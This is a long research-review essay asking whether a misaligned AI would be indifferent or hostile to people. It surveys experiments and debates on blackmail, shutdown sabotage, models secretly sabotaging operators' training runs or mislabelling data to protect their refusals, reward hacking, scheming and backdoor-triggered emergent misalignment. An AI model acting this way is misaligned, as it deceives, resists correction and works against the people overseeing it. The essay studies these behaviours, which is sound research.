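*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticised research of this kind a month after the study appeared. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. They argue that blackmail scenarios put a model under pressure, close off its other options and leave an unethical route open. Such scenarios show that a model can produce blackmail, but reveal little about how often it would do so in ordinary use.

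They also suspect that the cover story makes the behaviour look more sinister than it is. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two instructions. It might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better, but people wouldn't see that as a threat to humanity.

Salib accepts part of this criticism. He expects many models would have tried persuasion first if the emails had not shown other employees trying and failing. But he replies that, unlike the prompts in some earlier experiments, Anthropic's never told the models to put their goal above everything else. He adds that the models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, so an artificial scenario might understate the danger.

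*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasons that models write down before they blackmail Kyle affect the decision. The researchers took written reasoning from four models, cut it off at each sentence in turn, and had the model write the rest 100 times. Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that survival outranks ethics, were easy to eliminate and made almost no difference to the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The researchers conclude that the decision seems to come from noticing the leverage and forming a plan, and that the talk of survival is mostly justification after the fact. The paper's sentence categories do not include ill will towards Kyle, so the result weakens self-preservation as an explanation but does not directly test for hatred.

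A model may also act in a worrying way because it is confused. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, points out that the action alone therefore does not establish malign intent. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a clear example. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown command that arrives partway through a set of maths problems. The Google DeepMind researchers first warned Gemini 2.5 Pro that the command might come and that it must comply, and it went straight ahead with the shutdown in 84 per cent of runs. When they added that the shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so again when they said that a newer model would replace it.

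In a further test, Gemini received the shutdown command only after it had submitted its answers, when resisting could no longer help with the task. It complied every time, as did two OpenAI models. The indifferent machine in the table would also comply once resisting gained it nothing, but so would an obedient model that had misunderstood its priorities. The researchers favour the second explanation. One commenter on their post replied that the model might well recognise that staying on is useful for its goal, but give this less weight than a clear instruction. On that view, the motive to stay on remains even when an instruction outweighs it, and developers can't write an instruction for every situation.

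UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes an attempt to separate motives from accidents by varying 12 features of 11 simulated settings, in more than 600,000 runs of 23 models. Some features changed what a model stood to gain from misbehaving, or its chance of getting caught. Others, such as the date or the wording of an instruction, should not have mattered to a system that cared only about its goal. Each group accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour. Models took unsanctioned actions about 1.5 times as often when their goal conflicted with their operators' aims.

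These models respond to incentives, as an instrumentally hostile system would, but they respond about as much to other things. The researchers acknowledge that this even split depends partly on which features they chose. They also caution that a goal conflict might simply draw the model's attention to the chance to misbehave.

### The experiments in 2026

Newer models mostly pass the original tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios. Every model clearly refused to steal the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges seem to be refusals that were cut off when the model ran out of space. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, because these results are weak evidence of how models would behave in situations that developers have not seen.

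Anthropic's account of the improvement supports that caution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations, with no practice at using tools such as email. They think that when the model was faced with Kyle's inbox, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might.

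Training on close imitations of the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later Claude models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

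The same report describes new failures that researchers found by deliberately searching for them. One experiment comes close to directly testing whether misbehaviour depends on what it achieves. Models had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 per cent of its answers when the researchers said that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. The figure fell to 3 per cent when they said that developers would penalise the opposite label, so that a false answer would help to remove the refusals.

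The model's written reasoning suggests it was protecting refusals it thought were right. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged its employer's training run in 11 of 20 trials, after objecting that the procedure would stop another model from being able to withdraw consent. If these statements reflect what drove the behaviour, both models worked against their operators because they gave weight to someone else's interests. Adversarial behaviour can therefore come from a kind of care as well as from indifference or malice, and w may differ from one party to another.

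In 2025, *Good Models, Bad Choices* described it as reassuring that nobody had seen such dramatic misbehaviour outside experiments. Incidents with real systems in 2026 have weakened that argument, though they need separate examination.

### Does it matter to the victims?

Whether a machine kills people out of indifference or hatred affects what could have prevented their deaths. The deaths seem equally bad either way, so the distinction may not matter to the victims.

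In the table, raising the cost of every attack by a little more than 8 deters the indifferent machine from attacking at all, while deterring the malicious one takes an increase of more than 12. Surrender saves all six groups from the indifferent machine, provided that it believes them and doesn't need anything else they have. The malicious machine would still attack five of the groups if they surrendered. Against a hateful system, people would therefore have to rely much more on taking away its ability to do harm.

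Salib's legal proposal depends on this difference. Since AI systems seem to respond to incentives, he suggests that the law should act on them directly, perhaps by giving them legal duties and powers, as it does with corporations. This could work on a system with w = 0 if it expects to lose more from breaking the rules than it gains. The UK AISI results give the idea some support, although the models tested responded just as much to features unrelated to incentives.

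Such measures work only while people can still set back the system's goals or offer something that advances them. Once a system is powerful enough to take everything it needs at little risk, people can't deter it from harming them, and knowing that it has no malice toward them would not help them survive.

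## Do most possible goals ignore human beings?

The indifferent machines in the argument so far have w = 0 because writers imagined them that way. Defenders of the indifference model need a reason to expect real systems to have goals without people in them, and they usually offer a counting argument. The space of possible minds is vast, and few of the goals a mind could have refer to human welfare. Unless developers carefully aim an AI at one of those few, it will probably end up with one of the others and give people no weight in its plans.

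### The map of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky drew all possible minds as a sphere and put all of humanity in "a tiny little dot" inside it. He argued that people can't differ much from one another because they belong to one sexually reproducing species, and that no such limit applies to AI designs. He compared having a word for "AI" to having one for everything that isn't a duck. Two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

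Yudkowsky also estimated that if a mind's design takes up at most a trillion bits, there are about two to the trillionth power possible designs. Each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true. He therefore advised against saying that all minds do something or that none do. By this reasoning, the space of possible minds includes machines that hate people and machines that adore them. This supports the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't show how common each kind of machine is.

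Other writers do make a forecast. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, for example, predicts that by default, the outcomes an AI cares about won't include anything good, such as fun, love, art or beauty.

A forecast based on counting needs proportions, and these are hard to define. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. Infinite collections have no natural proportions. For example, the share of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are listed. In the usual order, the share is half. If one lists two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of the list is even. The claim that most goals leave people out therefore requires a rule for how much each goal counts, which mathematicians call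 a measure.

### Two answers from one list of goals

The share of possible goals that mention people depends heavily on how likely each goal is assumed to be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI gets its goal by drawing ten features from a list of 1,000, that the same feature can be drawn more than once, and that only one feature on the list concerns people. If every feature is equally likely to be drawn, about 1 per cent of goals mention people.

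Now suppose that training on human writing leaves the list of possible goals unchanged but gives each of the ten draws a 30 per cent chance of concerning people. The chance that none of the ten concerns people is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent, so about 97 per cent of goals drawn this way mention people. Even a 7 per cent chance on each draw would give a slim majority that do.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a blog post from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone picks a chord (a straight line across the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if one picks two points on the edge and joins them, 1/2 if one picks a radius and then a point on it where the chord will cross at a right angle, and 1/4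 if one picks a point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. All three methods treat every possibility as equally likely, and the question has no answer until somebody says how the chord is picked.

A commenter on the post replied that minds that value human happiness make up only a small part of almost any space of possible minds, unless one builds very specific information into how the space is defined. The author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, the author said, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution selected for legs. The author added that nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill people.

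The commenter is right that concern for people has to come from somewhere, but trillions of words of human writing contain a great deal of specific information. As an illustration, the commenter suggests that a superintelligent neural network picked blindly might have one chance in 10 to the power of 9,999 of being friendly. Starting from a network that has learned to predict human text might raise the chance to around 20 per cent, and further training might raise it to 50. These were the first numbers that came to mind, but even the commenter, who thinks counting arguments are informative, attributes nearly all of the increase to training.

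Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that, because so few possible proteins work, life could not have found them by chance. That argument overlooks natural selection, which kept whatever worked. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks training picks goals at random. It is less reassuring about whether AI will care about people, since selection preserved proteins for being useful, and concern for human welfare will survive training only if training favours it or at least leaves it alone.

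### The trouble with exactly zero

A goal that mentions people might be hostile to them. If favourable and hostile mentions were equally likely, a measure under which nearly every goal mentions people would produce about as much malice as care. Training probably doesn't make them equally likely, since developers reward helpful behaviour. But the 97 per cent in the example isn't reassuring without some idea of how many of those goals are hostile.

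Goals in the example leave people out completely because each feature is either present or absent. Suppose instead that every goal gives people a weight, which can be any number from −1 (malice) to 1 (care). The chance that a weight picked at random is exactly zero is nil, because zero is a single point among infinitely many. The counting argument would then predict no indifferent machines, and as many malicious ones as caring ones.

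With the numbers from the first example, the paperclip machine spares people's cities only if w is above 0.1. If it can't build over the cities, it gives up some paperclips to torment people only if w is below −0.1. If weights are spread evenly from −1 to 1, then 45 per cent of machines are malicious enough to torment people, 45 per cent care enough to spare the cities, and the remaining 10 per cent behave exactly as an indifferent machine would. If weights range only from −0.1 to 0.1, practically all machines behave that way.

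One way to defend the indifference model is to argue that goals are sparse, meaning that a typical goal gives exactly zero weight to nearly everything. This seems reasonable for a goal that someone writes down, because every extra item makes the description longer. Most people's goals are presumably sparse too, and give no weight to, say, the number of pebbles on a distant planet. But a language model consists of billions of numbers, hardly any of them exactly zero, and training adjusts them on text in which people appear almost everywhere. It would be odd if the model's preferences gave people exactly zero weight.

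The other answer is that the weight will be too small to ever change what the system does. This answer fits trained systems better, but it makes the claim about indifference depend on the situation. A system that gives people very little weight may still spare them when doing so barely interferes with its other goals, even if it wouldn't when the interference is large.

### Caring about nearly the right thing

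A positive weight on people helps them only if it is a weight on their welfare. A page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why training may not give an AI the goal its trainers intended, using the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner, and any of these would lead it to paint the barn. An AI that likes approving looks has a goal that mentions a person. But if it found an easier way to produce the look, concern for the owner's welfare would not stop it, so its w is zero in the sense used here.

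Yudkowsky went further in *Value is Fragile* (2009) and considered minds that share almost everything people value. He claimed that unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes the future, it will contain almost nothing of worth. Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. One of his example minds has every human value except the dislike of boredom, so it replays one perfect experience forever. Another wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done either. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

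Yudkowsky expected readers to object that a superintelligence would notice such a mistake. They might think, for instance, that any mind would find boredom useful. He replied that most goal-directed systems would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found, whereas people want novelty for its own sake because they happened to evolve that way. A mind without that desire has no reason to add it. He claimed that there was more than one value whose absence could ruin everything, but not that this was true of every value.

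In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples. The closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a system's values are close enough to human values that both rank ordinary outcomes the same way. A weak system chooses among ordinary outcomes, so people like the results. A very powerful system searches a far larger space, where the two rankings may diverge, and picks whatever scores highest by its own values. If the rankings are unrelated there, its choice will be no better for people than an outcome picked at random. The system would then in effect be indifferent to human welfare, treating it as if w were zero, even though it gives positive weight to something close to welfare.

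Carlsmith points out that the argument is far from conclusive, since it does not establish when the agreement breaks down. It also seems to treat too many people's values as disastrous. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life inside a machine that simulates happiness. Classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer an empty universe. If any small difference in values ruins everything, most people are paperclip maximizers from one another's point of view, and reading a book that slightly changes someone's values is a catastrophe by their original values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and expects that a great many people, given such power, would create something far better than paperclips. But if differences between people's values need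 not be disastrous, some differences between people and AI systems may not be either.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that training produces the errors Yudkowsky described. In each of his examples, one component of human values is missing entirely. Human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But image generators, which learn from huge numbers of photographs, almost never leave out noses. Grace suspects that a system trained on many examples of human values would likewise make small errors throughout rather than omit a whole component, and she can't think of a small error of that kind that would be disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have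 the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

One weakness of her comparison is that people can see at once when a generated face is wrong, but may not notice an error in a system's values until the system faces a choice that nobody tested. *On the fragility of values* places the problem at much the same point, arguing that human values are fragile while somebody is still trying to define them. Once a system has them fully spelled out, the paper argues, they are fairly robust, and adding an unrelated goal needn't spoil the result if that goal gives up little to accommodate them.

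How much this matters depends on how hard the system pursues its goal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith agrees that alien motivations, or human ones with small flaws, would be a serious problem in a system that optimises the long-run future as hard as it can. But he argues that developers don't need to build such a system, and that an AI with odd motivations could still be safe if it follows instructions reliably in the situations that matter.

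### A parody about addition

The most direct attack on reasoning by counting possible goals is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It targets an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other aims later. Carlsmith had argued in a report that a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could do equally well with almost any goal. By this reasoning, more schemers are possible, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. The claim that most goals ignore people has the same form.

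Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. A neural network that learns a general rule must respond to new problems in a specific way, whereas one that only memorises its training examples can respond in any way. There are more ways to memorise than to learn the rule, so training should nearly always produce networks that memorise and fail on new problems.

A neural network can be trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair while getting all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. The share of those that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Real networks still learn to add, and larger networks usually generalise better even though they can represent more ways to fail.

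Ordinary training avoids networks that fail on new data, although many of them are close to the networks it finds. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on problems outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope object that counting possible goals relies on the principle of indifference, a rule of probability that treats all outcomes as equally likely when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because manufacturers design them to land evenly. Applied instead to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, it implies that dice will often balance on a corner. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that an AI is a reasoning engine with a separate slot that training fills with a goal. Networks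 usually work better when training shapes the whole system for its task, and without a slot there is no list of goals to draw from. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

One of their own examples shows that an argument against scheming can succeed without removing the danger of indifference. They imagine a hospital's planning system that proposes many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that if it searched through enough plans, it would not blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, but it might find an odd plan that scores well, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The system would not be scheming, but a patient who needed an operation could die.

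### Counting programs instead of answers

Several defenders of the counting argument, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that one should count the programs or network settings that produce answers, whereas the parody counts ways of answering the problems. Suppose, for illustration, that programs are 20 bits long. A program that adds correctly needs 8 bits, and the other 12 can be anything, so 4,096 programs add correctly. A program that memorises needs 15 bits to store its training examples. That leaves 5 bits, so there are only 32 such programs, including all the ways they might answer new problems. Here, counting programs favours the general rule, as real training does.

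One commenter on the essay argued that the corrected count still predicts bad goals, because more programs contain an arbitrary goal than a helpful one. "The goal is helpfulness" takes longer to specify than "the goal is" followed by whatever is in the computer's memory. Another commenter asked what counting goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible estimate of its probability of heads is wrong, but a sensible person will estimate about 0.6 and be nearly right.

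The same sceptic cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI learned to play a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in only a couple of per cent of training games fixed the problem. The AI then learned to go for the coin, even though any number of strange rules would also have fit those few games.

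The defender answered that a sufficiently clever AI's behaviour would no longer reveal its goals. If it understands that it is in training, it will give the right answers whatever its goals are, because that is the best way to preserve its chance of achieving them. More examples would then not separate good goals from bad ones. The game-playing AI was far too simple for this. But the reply depends on the AI already having a hidden goal and being able to plan around training, and the defender conceded that without that possibility, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. If a system acquires its values before it can deceive anyone, what it learns from its examples matters much more than the number of goals it could have had.

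### What training seems to favour

Belrose and Pope think one can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. Belrose later suggested that systems trained on similar data may converge on similar concepts and values, as unrelated species evolve similar bodies. Human writing is full of people who want things for one another, so this view predicts that a language model's w will rarely be zero. The experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled transcripts, apparently to protect refusals it thought were right, fits that prediction better than the idea of a system that cares about nobody.

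Yudkowsky and Soares expect present training methods to produce minds with very alien preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on their book, objects that they rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. The objection has some force, since someone who believes a clever AI would behave well in training whatever its preferences can explain good behaviour as easily as bad. But it doesn't show that the preferences will be human, and the critics need evidence for that as much as Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence for their own claim.

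Defenders also answer that imitating human text need not produce human values. A system needs a lot of information about grief to predict what a grieving widow will write, but it doesn't have to grieve, just as an actor can play a drunk while sober. Belrose and Pope dismiss the idea of such a hidden actor as unfalsifiable speculation. The comparison still shows that fluent writing about kindness is weak evidence of kindness. A system's behavior when kindness sets back its assigned task is better evidence, and the blackmail experiments show that this evidence is mixed so far.

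After training a system to imitate, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that this could teach a highly capable system to deceive people for higher reward, and to acquire goals that conflict with human interests and carry over to new situations. The researcher Owain Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that small amounts of further training can also make a model more hostile to people.

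IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that used reinforcement learning to train models in settings where they could cheat, and measured both how well the models did the intended task and how often they cheated. In almost every setting, models learned to cheat without being told to. Where models graded their own work, for instance, they happened on a way to cheat, were rewarded for it and then did it more often. These results show that reward can teach a habit that the designers didn't want, but not that the habit replaces whatever concern for people a model learned from text.

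An AI's unintended motive would probably be quite unlike a goal picked at random from the space of minds. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* says the most notable candidate is some form of reward-seeking, and reports that various signs of it have already appeared. A system that wants high scores constantly takes people into account, because they or their software hand out the scores, but it gives their welfare no weight. The essay proposes satisfying such a system by giving it the score, as long as it hasn't been caught doing anything dangerous. This could remove much of its reason to act against people, unless it also wanted to make certain that nobody could ever take the score away.

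## Can a system trained on human writing learn malice?

Human writing could teach a model concern for people, but it also contains hatred, revenge and torture, as in Ellison's story about AM. We can't use the counting argument to predict which of these a model will learn. In 2001, Yudkowsky admitted that a fairly stupid AI might copy a punch from human literature. Something similar has since happened in experiments, and researchers disagree about how much it resembles malice.

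### How a model learns its characters

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. As Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues note in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts better if it represents what the writer feels. To predict a villain's lines, it likewise has to learn how villains think and talk. A persona is a character, including its typical attitudes, that a model has learned from text and can act out.

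In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to write the part of a helpful AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to a character in the novel. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people and fictional characters. The model can still write the other characters, and later training can make one of them more likely to appear.

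A single value of w may not be enough to describe a language model, because the model's behaviour depends on which character it is writing. AM's w is strongly negative, while the assistant's is presumably positive.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known by its internal name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. These conversations are weak evidence of a motive, because what a user writes affects which character the model plays, and some users were trying to provoke it. A controlled experiment is more informative.

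### Insecure code and admiration for AM

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported one in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. They discovered the effect by accident. As Evans explained in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a beginner asks for simple Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

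When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model answered that AIs are superior and that humans should be their slaves. It advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills, or to fill a closed room with carbon dioxide for a haunted-house effect. It chose Hitler and Goebbels as dinner guests. This is called emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after further training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

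The model also praised AM. Futurism quotes it as writing enthusiastically that Ellison's computer "kept five alive to torture for eternity out of spite and hatred". According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned models also named Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, as an inspiring AI. GPT-4o could presumably have summarised Ellison's plot just as well before the extra training, but after it, the model presented the torturer as something to admire.

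The Decoder reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about 20 per cent of the time, and that the original model never did. Fortune (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Evans's team later found substantially higher rates in GPT-4.1.

In the control experiments, training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code produced virtually none when the user had asked for it and given a reason, such as teaching. So training on insecure code made the model hostile only when the assistant in the examples seemed to be betraying someone who trusted it.

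The researchers also considered whether the training had only removed the model's safeguards, as a jailbreak does. A jailbroken model helps users who ask for something harmful. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests, but it gave harmful advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

Even examples without words could produce the effect. The team prompted one model to be evil and had it generate lists of numbers, some with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They trained another model on the lists without the instruction to be evil, and it also gave misaligned answers when questions were formatted like the training data. In another version, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The model was then hostile only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed it.

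Evans's explanation is that a good assistant would rarely hide a flaw in a beginner's code, while a malicious one might well hide one. So each training step can make the flawed code more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious. An assistant that was malicious only about code would fit the examples equally well, but none of them rewards the model for staying kind in other situations.

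### A villain inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the malicious character inside the model. They first showed that training data other than insecure code could also bring it out. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and each set caused broad misalignment. After training on the bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or print counterfeit notes. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code.

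Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad advice, but it had the same broad effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misbehaviour was "easy to specify" because the model already had a representation of it from pretraining. Models trained this way sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they were playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as one with a "bad boy" persona.

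To find that representation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened them to see what changed. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models that had received the harmful training.

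This intervention is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. But the features are an odd basis for hatred, since several of the ten most influential ones respond to sarcasm, satire or fiction, including jokes about what not to do. Turning up the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character.

The effect was also easy to reverse. After further training on only 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers in 0.1 per cent of cases. When the 120 examples were instead correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, the rate was 0.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

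### A matter of distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model learns to give harmful answers to the training prompts, and then also gives harmful answers to other prompts that it represents similarly. They deny that it takes on a general evil persona.

The researchers tested this in 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. Before the harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity on 822 ordinary user prompts and measured how far each was from the average for the training prompts. After the training, another model scored how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score. A value of −1 would mean that a closer prompt always got a more evil answer, and 0 would mean no relation. The figure probably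 overstates the support for the theory a little, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and reported the result from the network layer where it was best.

Examples written as requests for advice also caused much more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. Different datasets did not always push a model in the same internal direction. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

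Their case against personas rests on comparing the fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. Distance from the training data predicted how hostile the fine-tuned models were (mean correlation −0.75 across four models) but seemed unrelated to hostility in the prompted ones (−0.08). The second average is misleading because it combines figures as different as −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. In the model with −0.66, the prompted version followed almost exactly the same pattern as the fine-tuned version.

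The comparison also assumes that a persona must appear everywhere. An instruction to be evil precedes every question, whereas further training might make an evil character likely only in certain situations. Distance helps predict where hostility will appear but does not explain why the model generalises to hostility in particular. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, the model learned to write the same sort of code but stayed friendly. Li and colleagues tested only training on written examples, so their results also do not explain why simply rewarding a model for wrong answers produced misalignment.

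The two explanations may be more similar than the titles suggest. Both are consistent with a model that has learned hostile characters and plays them more readily in some contexts than in others, but not with a model that wants to hurt people whatever the topic.

### What misaligned models report about themselves

Researchers can also ask a model whether it is malicious. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on the insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were, which intentions the models claimed to have, and how the models described themselves on contrasts such as good or evil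 and harmless or harmful. All three measures run from 0 to 1.

| Average for the three sizes | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions | Self-rating as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The original models scored 0.07 for harmful answers and near zero for harmful intentions. The self-ratings therefore changed in the right direction, but the retrained models still described themselves as nearly harmless while giving many harmful answers. The smallest model showed this most clearly, scoring 0.60 for harmful answers and 0.08 for harmful intentions. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as misaligned without examining itself.

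Some of the questions also don't separate malice from indifference. In one, the harmful choice is to accept or increase harm "if it serves your goals", which an indifferent machine would also choose. When asked what they would do with complete freedom, the misaligned trivia models mentioned world domination, creating chaos and conquering the digital universe, but also replacing human jobs and collecting all data. These answers resemble a mix of film plots more than a single coherent aim.

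### Feeding a model stories about good and bad AIs

If models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, developers could change how models behave by changing the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch.

For one version of the model, the researchers removed text about AI. Their filter flagged any document that mentioned Skynet, HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), an AI company or an AI safety organisation. It also flagged documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". It flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. For two other versions, they kept the ordinary text and added documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well.

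The researchers then described situations to each version and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had based the extra documents on some of these questions but not the others. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining text | Questions used for the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
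| Stories of bad AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Training on stories of good AIs helped far more than removing stories of bad ones. Training on stories of bad AIs made the model only slightly worse, and no worse on the separate questions. All four versions then went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on stories of good AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to large models that act on their own.

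The study provides less evidence about malice than the presence of Skynet suggests. Its misaligned options mostly offered the AI something useful, such as more resources or protection from shutdown, so they resemble instrumental hostility. Only a few of the filtered texts may have been about machines that hate. The training data also includes warnings about indifferent machines, and a model can learn that role from them.

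Pretraining on stories about good AIs did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions further training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and every version became broadly misaligned. After training on the financial advice, the version pretrained on stories about good AIs recommended "absolute censorship" as a policy for a ruler of the world. Pretraining had changed which character the model usually adopted, but a small amount of harmful data could still make it adopt another.

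### Anger without a grudge

Malice does not require feelings, but representations of emotion could still push a model towards harm. To look for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, and averaged its internal activity over each emotion's stories to get a pattern for that emotion.

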